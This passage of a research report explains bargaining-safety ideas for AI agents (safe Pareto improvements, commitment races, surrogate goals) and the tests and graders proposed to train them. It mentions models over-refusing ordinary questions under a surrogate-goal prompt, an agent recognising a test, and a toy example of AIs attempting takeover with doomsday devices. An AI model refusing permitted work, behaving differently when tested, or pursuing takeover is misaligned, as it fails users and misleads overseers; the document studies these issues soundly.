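3. It works out which plan would have been best given the revised probabilities, among those that fit what it has already done.

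There is no agreed method for the second step. One suggestion is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, so an agent that thought one was twice as likely as another should still think so. Critics reply that discovering a new possibility may itself be a reason to change those relative probabilities. Macé and colleagues leave open which method to use and whether an agent should be equally open-minded about its values.

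*Geometric UDT* (2025) makes some of these ideas more explicit. It divides an agent's starting beliefs into separate hypotheses and treats them like parties to a bargain. The agent chooses the policy with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses, where each gain is the improvement over an agent that updates on evidence. This gives developers a formula, but someone still has to supply the hypotheses.

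A grader would find the first step especially hard, because it would have to know whether the agent had never thought of the new possibility. A language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly read about irrational opponents, and might just not have mentioned them. The grader couldn't tell from the result of a game either, because an open-minded agent with a starting probability of 5 per cent and a closed-minded agent would both crash into a crazy opponent.

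The proposal also does not guarantee that an agent will stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent in a race might therefore decide to become closed-minded.

### Testing language models for haste

DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse hasty commitments. One test would look for cases where a model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out an SPI, including when the user asks for it. In another, a model would face a high-stakes decision with a clear reason to investigate and enough time and tools to do so. The grader would check whether the model looked for relevant information before committing.

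DiGiovanni wants to start with simple conversations, then have models negotiate through subagents, and later use more realistic simulations. The agenda refers to one preliminary example, which can't show how often models make such mistakes. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* announces a guide to the next steps, including a rough account of which behaviour is unambiguously bad. It reports no results.

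Grading only unambiguous mistakes is easier, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A model is clearly careless if it locks in a demand when it would lose nothing by waiting an hour for verification. But in the 60 per cent example, an AI that puts *p* at 10 per cent gains 5 on average by locking in, so a grader can't call this a mistake from the AI's own point of view. Tests for carelessness wouldn't show whether a model will race when it expects to gain by racing. To train against racing, a developer would have to reward waiting in these cases too, and decide how much expected payoff the agent should give up.

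DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. He also worries that trying to correct the failures could have large side effects. For example, a model trained to avoid haste might delay the commitments that make an SPI possible.

### The simplest checkable version

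A developer could write a list of binding steps and train the agent never to take one without first getting its principal's approval. The list might include signing contracts above a set value, posting collateral, deploying a successor with instructions it can't change, and altering the agent's own training or permanent instructions. A grader would search the action log for listed steps and check that each was approved beforehand. The agent would have to recognise the steps on the list, but it wouldn't have to predict what other agents will do or judge whether waiting is worthwhile.

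Training situations are easy to produce because a developer can give an agent chances to sign contracts, pay deposits and create subagents in a test environment, and can vary the pressure to hurry. Training must also include cases where the principal is slow to answer and waiting loses the deal. Otherwise, the agent may learn to ask the principal only when it loses nothing by waiting.

The list can't cover a commitment the agent makes only by thinking, such as becoming updateless. It also leaves out public promises that are binding only because breaking them would ruin the agent's reputation. The rule allows any commitment a hasty principal approves, but it blocks useful ones when the principal can't answer in time or no longer exists. An exception for those cases would require the agent to judge which commitments are safe to make without approval, and the grader would have to judge whether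 the agent was right.

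## Accepting safe Pareto improvements

When it gets the chance, an agent disposed to accept safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) agrees to these changes in how the parties bargain. It may still threaten others and refuse to compromise, but failed bargaining does less damage once an SPI is in place. A hasty commitment can rule out a later SPI.

DiGiovanni gives single combat as a historical precedent, though he thinks it differs from SPIs in important ways. Two armies that each send out a champion still end up with a winner and a loser, but they lose one man instead of thousands.

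### The definition

Suppose two parties plan to use strategies p₁ and p₂. A strategy can be conditional, so that what one party does depends on what the other has committed to. Write p for the pair of strategies, and U₁(p) and U₂(p) for the payoffs that result. A transformation f replaces the pair with a new one, f(p). It is an SPI on a set P of strategy pairs if

U₁(f(p)) ≥ U₁(p) and U₂(f(p)) ≥ U₂(p) for every p in P.

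In words, for every pair of original strategies in the set, each party does at least as well after the change as it would have without it. Economists say the new outcome weakly Pareto-dominates the old one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) also requires that at least one party does strictly better for at least one of these pairs, which rules out changes that do nothing.

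Most agreements don't meet this standard. In Chicken, the two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would expect to do worse by agreeing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that both drivers may expect this, and that each has a reason to claim to expect it even if they don't. An SPI avoids this dispute because it improves on the result however the game would have gone.

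The larger the set P, the stronger the claim. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider principals who send representatives to play a game for them. The principals don't need probabilities for how the representatives will play. They assume only that no representative will choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that representatives will play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

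### A milder outcome in the asset example

Suppose the threatener and the target agree that if the target refuses, the threatener will do something milder than the harm it announced, such as blocking the target's files for a week instead of deleting them. If it does this, the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 5. The threatener still demands the asset, and the target still concedes half the time.

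| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Executed threat | −2 | −20 |
| Agreed milder outcome | −1 | −5 |
| Average with the executed threat | +4 | −15 |
| Average with the milder outcome | +4.5 | −7.5 |

The threatener now averages 4.5 (half of 10 minus half of 1), and the target averages −7.5 (half of −10 plus half of −5). If the target concedes with probability *q*, the change is worth 1 − *q* to the threatener and 15(1 − *q*) to the target, so both gain unless the target always concedes, in which case neither gains or loses. The change is therefore an SPI on the set of strategies in which the threatener makes its threat and the target concedes at some fixed rate.

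But the target has to keep conceding at that rate even though it no longer has a reason to. It loses 10 by conceding, whereas refusing used to lose it 20 and now loses it only 5. A target that reconsidered would always refuse, and the threatener's average payoff would fall from 4 to −1. A threatener that foresaw this would reject the change.

To accept an SPI of this kind, an agent therefore has to agree to the milder outcome and still bargain as though conflict would be as damaging as before. The second requirement is likely to be harder to train, because the agent has to ignore the reduction in damage, which would normally change its best response.

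### A renegotiation program, step by step

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over what values to give a successor. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. Each writes a program to negotiate for it and submits the program to a central server. A's program demands a 50 per cent share of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

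Either AI could instead submit a renegotiation program, which contains its original program and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its original program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs.
3. If the result would be conflict, it proposes a replacement that is better for both sides. Here, the replacement is that both AIs attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.
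4. If the other side has proposed the same replacement, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it follows its original program.

If both AIs submit renegotiation programs that propose the same replacement, A still demands 50 per cent, B still demands 80 per cent and A still refuses. They then fight over the successor, but nobody triggers the device. If only one AI submits a renegotiation program, or if the two programs propose different replacements, the device goes off as before.

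To accept this replacement, an AI must judge that its principal would prefer a takeover struggle to the doomsday device. It doesn't have to estimate how strong that preference is, so the value judgment is easier than deciding what share of the successor's values is worth a given risk of war.

A replacement could also avoid the fight altogether. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that two parties on the verge of war over territory could accept a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the territory example, the stronger state would win the lottery 60 per cent of the time, and the lottery would be worth 60 to it and 40 to the weaker state, compared with 50 and 30 for war. But the states would have to agree on the odds, and disagreement about who would win may have brought them to the verge of war.

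### Reasons to hesitate

By definition, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves nobody worse off than the parties' original strategies would have. A party may still have good reason to refuse one, because the prospect of an SPI can affect which strategies the parties choose in the first place.

In the earlier example, two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource worth 100. Suppose each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will lock in its demand. If a fight destroys the resource, locking in is worth 36 on average and waiting is worth 46, so both wait and get 50. Now suppose they have agreed to a milder kind of fight that leaves each with 30. Locking in is then worth 48, so both lock in, fight and get 30. The agreement made fighting less destructive, but it left both AIs worse off because it also made them more aggressive.

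A party will therefore want to know whether its counterpart is demanding more because of the SPI. DiGiovanni describes two standards for judging this:

- **Participation independence:** a party makes the same demand as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a party makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known, before choosing its demand, that its counterpart would not take part.

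The difference matters when a party sets its demand before it knows who it is dealing with. Suppose an AI would normally demand 50 per cent. It expects most counterparts to accept SPIs, which would make failed bargaining less harmful, so it demands 60 per cent from everyone. This satisfies participation independence because the AI demands 60 per cent whether or not a particular counterpart accepts SPIs. It violates foreknowledge independence because the AI would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that this counterpart would not accept SPIs.

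The case for participation independence is simple, because a party that accepts an SPI from a counterpart meeting this standard is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it protects parties that don't use SPIs. Without that protection, a counterpart without an SPI in the example above would face a demand for 60 instead of 50, and a fight at full cost if it refused. He describes both definitions as provisional.

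A developer could also violate foreknowledge independence long before any negotiation, by training a tougher negotiator because the developer expects SPIs to limit the damage. The agent's transcripts wouldn't reveal that its developer had done this. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's similar worry that people might make decisions differently for years because they know their AI will later have a surrogate goal (a special case of an SPI).

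Some counterparts might refuse the SPI and bargain harder against anyone known to accept one. An agent can try to discourage this by offering the milder outcome only to counterparts that don't do this. A counterpart that raised its demand would then lose the protection that made a higher demand attractive. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that counterparts may respond to cruder information, such as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, rather than the exact terms of its offer.

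Finally, the parties may disagree about which SPI to use. In the asset example, the threatener might propose replacing the executed threat with an outcome of 0 for itself and −15 for the target, while the target proposes −2 and −1. Either proposal would leave both sides at least as well off as the executed threat, which gives them −2 and −20. But if each insists on its own proposal, the threatener carries out the original threat. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It resembles the bargaining problem that SPIs were supposed to make less dangerous, although here even the target's less favoured option leaves it 5 better off than the executed threat.

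### When each party has a reason to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, parties have a reason to use renegotiation programs even if they haven't agreed to. They study games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Players maximise their expected payoffs, but their beliefs about each other may be wrong.

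In their example, two AI assistants each choose one of three slots for a meeting between their principals, who will meet only if the assistants choose the same slot. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, each insists on its own principal's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen, and both principals get 0. If both had used renegotiation programs that proposed the third slot, each principal would have got 1.

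The paper first shows that a player never expects to do worse by putting its original program inside a renegotiation program, as long as the player is certain its counterpart won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the two sides propose the same replacement, the player does at least as well as before, and if they don't, its program acts just as the original would have. To conclude that players will use these programs, the paper also assumes that they choose to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way.

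Two players could both renegotiate and still propose different replacements, so this result doesn't solve the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of replacements it would accept, and let the list depend on the other player's program. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. If the lists don't overlap, both players follow their original programs.

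They prove that players who use these lists have a reason to include enough outcomes to guarantee each player a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is their payoff in the efficient outcome they like least, where an outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the scheduling problem, the efficient outcomes are the first two slots, so each principal gets at least 1.

The guarantee can be much weaker in other cases. If two parties are dividing 100 and every division is efficient, each party's least favoured division gives it nothing, so the guarantee only rules out results worse than conceding the full 100. In the asset example, the efficient outcomes are no threat and a concession, so the threatener would be guaranteed at least 0 and the target at least −10. The milder outcome, which gives the threatener −1 and the target −5, is an SPI, but it leaves the threatener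 below its guaranteed 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues explain why a player might not offer more than this. If it also lists outcomes that are better for its counterpart, the counterpart has a reason to remove the player's favourites from its own list. They show that players can hold beliefs under which they do no better than the guaranteed minimum.

The proofs assume an idealised setting in which both players submit their programs at the same time, know all the payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. The guarantee also requires each player to be certain that its counterpart won't respond to a longer list by making its own list less favourable. In his later agenda, DiGiovanni says the program with lists needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but hasn't confirmed it. He also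 reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitments.

A language model differs from these programs because its developers can't tell from its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) how it would have answered a different offer, and a counterpart usually can't see the weights at all. Contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain are closer to the theory, and DiGiovanni and colleagues mention them as a possible application. A developer might therefore have more success training an agent to write such a contract than trying to make the agent itself transparent.

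### The justification gap

An SPI can be better than the parties' default strategies without being the best choice available. Oesterheld called this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. DiGiovanni explains the gap using Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, in which principals compare an SPI with telling their representatives to play the real game. The SPI is better for everyone however the representatives play. But a principal could also have given its representative other instructions, and the framework doesn't show that the SPI is better than those.

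Suppose the target in the asset example can send a representative to deal with the threatener. The target loses 15 on average with ordinary instructions and 7.5 with the milder outcome. But it could also instruct its representative never to concede. If the threatener learned of this in time, it would have no reason to make the threat and the target would lose nothing, but if the threatener had already committed itself, the target would lose 20. The target can't decide whether to take that risk just by comparing 7.5 with 15.

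DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by finding a change that is a safe Pareto improvement whatever programs the parties start with, including a program that never concedes. He, Clifton and Macé try to do this in their paper. The definition would then have no privileged default, but the parties would still need a reason to agree to the change.

Because of this gap, trainers can't assume that an agent is making a mistake when it refuses a safe Pareto improvement. The agent may have found a better alternative, or it may wrongly believe it has.

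### Promises that others can check

A change to a representative's preferences is hard to prove to others. In their earlier paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect. One method is a token game, in which each party writes down a move in secret and both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the parties have promised to take particular real actions depending on which moves are revealed.

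Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper gives an example based on Chicken, in which the players can also promise each other payments. The second player has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for it. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| Moves | Original game | Token game |
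|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player reveals "dare" and the second reveals "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both reveal "dare", they run a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

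Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This keeps the strategic situation the same, because any gamble worth taking in the original game is still worth taking in the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that a player who would have dared in the original game will also choose "dare" in the token game. Since no payoff is lower than before, the token game is an SPI.

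An observer can check the revealed moves, the lottery and the payment without knowing how either player thinks, but not whether the players chose the moves they would have chosen in the original game. That remains an assumption, though the players have no obvious reason to choose differently when the structure of the game is preserved.

The available SPIs depend on what the parties can promise. A similar version of Chicken without the option to concede has no SPI based on token games and payments, because every outcome except a crash already gives the players a total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players could still benefit by selling a security to an outside investor for a fixed price in advance. If both then reveal "dare", they avoid the real crash but pay the investor the 24 they save, leaving each with −9, as if they had crashed. If the investor expects each player to dare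 one time in six, the security is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67.

In tests of several methods on randomly generated games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player, allowing payments in token games made SPIs much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make the selection problem harder, since payments give the players another way to divide the gains, and they may therefore have more trouble agreeing on an SPI.

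### What a grader can settle

If a developer writes down a game and its payoffs, a grader can check whether a proposed change is an SPI. In the Chicken example, the grader confirms that no payoff in the token game is lower than the corresponding payoff in the original game, and that a single formula converts each player's old payoffs into the new ones.

SPIs can become harder to check as games grow. One kind of SPI consists of promises not to use certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking a proposed SPI of this kind is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which no known method does quickly in every case. Finding such an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for all large games. But when token moves can lead to lotteries over real outcomes, a computer can quickly check whether an SPI exists. A developer can also keep training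 games small enough to check every possibility.

| Question | Can a grader answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this change an SPI in a game with stated payoffs? | Yes, by comparing payoffs, at least in small games |
| Does this game have an SPI the agent could have suggested? | Yes, if the developer has stated which promises are possible |
| Did the agent raise its own demand because of the SPI? | Not from one transcript, but the developer can compare repeated runs |
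| Did the counterpart raise its demand because of the SPI? | Only if the developer controls the counterpart or can examine its program |
| Was it reasonable for the agent to refuse? | Usually not |

To check the agent's own demands, a developer can run the same negotiation several times. In some runs, before the agent makes its demand, the counterpart announces that it won't take part in an SPI. If the agent demands less on average in those runs, the possibility of an SPI has made it more aggressive. This test wouldn't detect a change the developer had already trained into the agent. It could also fail if the agent recognised the test.

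Judging a refusal is much harder. Suppose an AI turns down the milder outcome in the asset example and explains that the threatener would make more threats if carrying them out hurt it less. The strength of this reason depends on what the threatener would have done without the offer. The AI might also be holding out for a different SPI, doubting that the threatener will keep its word, or planning to commit to never conceding. A grader would have to judge the AI's beliefs about the threatener, and researchers still disagree about some of the theory needed to do so.

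Penalising every refusal would remove the need for this judgment but could make the agent exploitable. A counterpart could raise its demand, offer to make the resulting conflict less destructive, and rely on the agent to accept. The offer might be a real SPI given the higher demand, but the agent would still be worse off than if the counterpart had never expected to make the offer.

### Testing language models' understanding of SPIs

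DiGiovanni's agenda includes planned tests for several kinds of failure besides hasty commitments. In comprehension tests, a model would read material defining SPIs, then answer questions with objectively right answers, such as whether a proposal is an SPI. Reasoning tests would check a model's arguments for clear mistakes. A model would fail if it refused an SPI because it was confused about the other side's incentives, but not if it had a legitimate reason to refuse. Another test would check whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. Researchers would also present situations where an SPI is clearly advisable and see whether a model suggests one.

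The comprehension tests should be the easiest to grade. A developer could generate thousands of small games, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld did, calculate which changes are SPIs, and use the results as an answer key. The reasoning tests need a grader who understands the theory well enough to tell a confused argument from an unusual but sound one.

DiGiovanni reports that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they help with some conceptual tasks. He describes this evidence as anecdotal and gives no scores. This weakness would matter most if a disposition required the agent to judge for itself whether accepting an SPI was wise. An agent that only had to compare two payoffs for each side could manage with much less understanding.

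He also plans a benchmark to measure how well models can do research on SPIs. One task would ask a model to find places in a complicated document where the author has confused different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". The same distinction separates participation independence from foreknowledge independence, so a model that confuses the two could approve a counterpart that meets only the weaker standard. By default, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to use the benchmark internally instead of giving it to AI companies as a training target, because of concerns about advancing models' general conceptual reasoning.

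One simple remedy the agenda proposes to test is explaining SPIs well in models' prompts. If this works, developers may be able to improve models' understanding without further training. But a model that understands an SPI isn't necessarily willing to accept it. It could answer every comprehension question correctly and still turn down the milder outcome in a negotiation, or accept it and then raise its demands.

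### The simplest checkable version

A developer could have both sides fix their demands before anyone mentions an SPI. If the demands are incompatible, the environment would then offer to replace the conflict with a stated outcome that is at least as good for each side and better for at least one. The agent would have to always accept. In the asset example, it would accept −1 and −5 in place of −2 and −20, whichever side it was on.

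A grader needs only the two pairs of payoffs and the agent's answer. The agent has to recognise that the new outcome is no worse for either side, but it doesn't have to predict what anyone will do, because both sides have already made their choices. Developers can produce as many training episodes of this kind as they want. They should include offers that would leave one side worse off, so that the agent doesn't learn to accept every offer.

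Fixing demands before an offer prevents an agent from raising its demand in response to that offer. Over many episodes, though, the agent may learn that an offer usually follows a failed negotiation. A threatener that expects the milder outcome gains on average from threatening if the target concedes more than one time in eleven. Without that expectation, the target would have to concede more than one time in six. Training could therefore produce an agent that accepts every SPI but also makes more threats. A grader that scored one episode at a time would miss this, so the developer would have to compare the agent's demands with those of a copy trained on the same games without the offers.

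The rule also leaves out finding an SPI, choosing between several, and checking that the other side will honour the agreement. Outside a training game, nobody supplies the payoffs, so the agent would have to judge whether its principal preferred the replacement. The rule doesn't cover offers that arrive before the parties have set their demands, and an agent may have good reason to refuse such offers.

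## Adopting surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent that its principal doesn't care about. The agent takes threats against this goal (surrogate threats) as seriously as threats against what the principal really values (default threats). Many safe Pareto improvements need both sides' agreement, but a target can adopt a surrogate goal alone. The goal helps only if threateners believe the target has it and choose to direct their threats at it.

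In Baumann's original example, Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice decides to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Her utility function changes from U to U + V, where V is very negative if the sphere exists. Bob can now threaten to create the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses, he creates a harmless sphere instead of killing her.

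### A threat to burn 2

Suppose the target in the asset example has an agent that minds the threatener burning 2 of its own money as much as it minds the threatener spending 2 to do a harm of 20. The threatener announces that it will burn 2 unless it receives the asset. The agent concedes half the time, as before.

| | Threatener | Target's principal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent concedes | +10 | −10 |
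| The agent refuses a default threat | −2 | −20 |
| The agent refuses a surrogate threat | −2 | 0 |
| Average with default threats | +4 | −15 |
| Average with surrogate threats | +4 | −5 |

The threatener does equally well with either threat. The principal still loses 5 on average because the agent sometimes hands over the asset, but no longer loses anything when the agent refuses.

### Concession equivalence

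Concession equivalence is a weaker requirement that covers only how often a model concedes to threats, which developers can measure more easily than what it cares about. An agent satisfies it if it concedes to a surrogate threat as often as it would concede to an equally credible default threat that costs the threatener *k* times as much. With *k* = 1, equally credible surrogate and default threats succeed equally often if they cost the threatener the same amount.

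A threatener facing an agent with *k* = 1 has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni therefore describes a surrogate goal as one the agent cares about slightly more than the original. If *k* is 1.25, a threat to burn 1.60 works as well as a default threat that costs 2 to carry out, so the threatener averages 4.2 instead of 4 and has a reason to switch. But threats also become profitable against tougher targets. The threatener now gains on average if the target concedes more than 14 per cent of the time, down from 17 per cent, so a developer would want *k* only just above 1.

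Having the agent concede less often to default threats also makes the surrogate threat more attractive. But if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and makes a default threat, the agent is more likely to refuse. This can hurt the principal, because carrying out a default threat does real harm.

An agent can satisfy concession equivalence without caring whether money is burnt, by following a rule about how to respond to threats. The concession rates are what matter to a threatener choosing between two threats. But the difference between following a rule and having a real goal matters when the agent can revise its own policy, because an agent that doesn't care about the burning has a reason to drop the rule.

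### Choosing something harmless to care about

When nobody is threatening an agent, it shouldn't waste effort on its surrogate goal. Baumann therefore chose the platinum sphere, which hardly ever occurs naturally. He also suggests a dormant goal, under which Alice minds a sphere only if somebody creates it to carry out a threat. A dormant goal interferes less with her other aims, but she has to tell threats from ordinary trade, which raises the problem of baselines again. She has one advantage over a grader looking for forbidden threats, because a threatener that wants to use the surrogate goal has a strong reason to make its threat clear.

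The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original one. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Even with separate goals, he might raise the stakes by threatening her life as well as threatening her with the sphere. Baumann thinks a goal without an upper limit is safer, such as minding larger spheres more, because Bob can then raise the stakes with a larger sphere instead.

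Finally, the new goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. Alice will face more extortion if it makes them more attractive. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish people who adopt such goals by targeting what those people originally cared about. The right balance can also shift, for example if better mining technology makes platinum spheres cheap.

Burning money meets several of these conditions. People rarely do it, a threatener can always burn more, and burning $100 costs $100 whatever happens to mining technology. The agent still needs to know what the default threat would cost, which may be much less obvious.

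### Four ways to give a language model the goal

Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer tested this kind of equivalence in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spend a stated sum spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. In the pointless version, it threatens to waste the money on something neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed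 each one twice and corrected most of them.

A model had to recommend either giving in or ignoring the threat. The researchers collected 20 answers to each threat and used the share that gave in as the model's concession rate. They compared four methods:

1. **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals, asks the model to adopt one about burning money, and gives examples of surrogate threats, other threats and harmless statements.
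2. **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as the default threat the threatener would otherwise have made. A third prompt asks for a response to the rewritten text.
3. **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but the model that rewrites the threats has had further training on matched pairs.
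4. **End-to-end fine-tuning.** The model trains on surrogate threats paired with the answers it should give to them.

Each of the three steps runs in a separate context, so the model making the final decision never sees the surrogate threat or any mention of surrogate goals. If the first two steps worked perfectly, that model would respond exactly as it would to the default threat. A model that did everything in one context might notice that nobody would get hurt and become less willing to give in.

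For the fourth method, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one variant, they paired the model's own answers to default threats with the matching surrogate threats, so the training answers discussed rumours or lawsuits even though the threat was to burn money. This worked surprisingly well, probably because the two versions of each scenario were very similar. Training on answers from the more capable GPT-4 worked less well than training on the model's own.

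When the training answers came from a source other than the original model, the researchers had to adjust the share of answers that gave in to the threat. Suppose the original model gives in to a default threat 2 times in 10, but the other source's answers give in to the surrogate threat 5 times in 10. The researchers would discard some of the answers that gave in until there were 2 for every 8 that didn't.

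### How closely the responses matched

The main measure was the mean squared difference, across scenarios, between the original model's rate of conceding to the default threat and the modified model's rate of conceding to the surrogate threat. Comparing the rates within each scenario matters because the modified model could match the original's average while getting every scenario wrong. For example, if the original model conceded 80 per cent of the time in one scenario and 20 per cent in another, a modified model with those rates swapped would still average 50 per cent.

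Chance makes even identical models look different. If a model concedes exactly half the time to both threats, the squared difference between its concession rates in two sets of 20 answers will average 0.025. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this noise, so their scores can fall slightly below zero. A true score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

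Fine-tuning matched the default behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. The order was the same for every model on which the researchers could compare them.

| | Simple prompt | Three steps | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats treated like default threats | Much the worst | Close second | Best |
| Responses to default threats | Changed noticeably | No measurable change | No measurable change |
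| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Good results | Generally good results |
| Change in behaviour without a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | About 9 points |
| General ability tests | Large drops for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to prompting. The standard instructions required every model to ignore any threat that wouldn't harm its user, while the surrogate-goal prompt required it to take some such threats seriously. The prompt gave the new instructions priority, but the model still had to reconcile the two sets. In the three-step method, the model that made the decision never faced this conflict.

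GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that the researchers got usable answers from the three-step method for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The translator has to write a realistic threat, which safety training may make a model less likely to do. Fine-tuning a separate translator could help. The researchers trained theirs on 71 scenarios and kept the other 30 for testing.

They also tested whether the behaviour carried over to a different kind of scenario. In every training scenario for this variant, carrying out the default threat would have been both costly to the target and immoral, for example because it involved violence or lies. None of the 32 test scenarios had this feature. They draw no separate conclusion from this variant. Even perfect results would be limited evidence, because all the scenarios came from the same process and used the same surrogate goal.

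The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better, which would weaken the case for the more elaborate methods. They might also give in to threats less often, which would leave less behaviour to match. Finding out would require repeating the tests with current models.

### Side effects

A model that tried to prevent any burning of money could give its principal bad advice. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In 266 of them, somebody planned to burn the money, often as performance art, and in the other 950 it might burn by accident. The model chose between an action that would save the money and one that had some other purpose.

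The three-step method changed these choices least, because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question, but some models' choices still changed by as much as 5 percentage points. The simple prompt without written reasoning produced a change of more than 10 points, which the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

Simple prompting also affected unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did as well as before. But GPT-4 became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements about its values and aims. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell only under the simple prompt, and only for some models. So a prompt that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

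These tests compare models before and after the change, so a developer can run them without deciding what the ideal response is. But even slightly different advice, given in thousands of ordinary conversations, could harm an agent's principal more than the change helps in a few rare threats.

### Models that never gave in, and models that gave in to anything

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Such a model has a concession rate of zero for both default and surrogate threats, so it satisfies concession equivalence without any training. The researchers weren't sure whether never giving in was unreasonable, but it would have made their experiment pointless. They rewrote the instructions to say that giving in is sometimes rational and that models should always concede to a highly effective threat.

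Other models gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to them as readily as to default threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain this. Someone who demands $100 and threatens otherwise to "bake nine loafs of extremely salty bread" presumably has some reason to think the other person minds. A model that predicts text could therefore learn that threats matter even when it can't see why. The researchers told the models to ignore pointless threats as well.

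An agent that concedes to every threat also satisfies concession equivalence, but it would be disastrous for its principal because anyone could extort it by threatening to waste a little money. A matching score is therefore meaningful only if the agent sometimes concedes to default threats, sometimes refuses them, and reliably ignores pointless ones.

This also limits what the experiment shows about models' ordinary behaviour. The "default" concession rates came from models given long instructions about when to give in. A deployed model with a policy of refusing all threats would need different training, and its developer might not want to make it more willing to concede just to give it a useful surrogate goal.

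### A standard that doesn't depend on fairness

Concession equivalence compares an agent with itself, so a grader doesn't need to judge whether conceding half the time is wise or whether the threatener deserves anything. A developer who wanted to pay a threatener to leave the agent alone would have to estimate how much the threatener could otherwise extort. A surrogate goal avoids that estimate by keeping the agent's existing concession rate, whatever it is.

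But a grader can't tell from one transcript whether an agent treats surrogate threats the way it treats default threats. If the agent gives in to a default threat a quarter of the time, it should give in to the matching surrogate threat just as often, so no single concession or refusal is a mistake. Even with 20 answers, the measured rate for an agent that concedes half the time will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. A developer therefore has to reward whole batches of answers or, as in the fine-tuning experiments, train the agent to copy its sampled responses to default threats.

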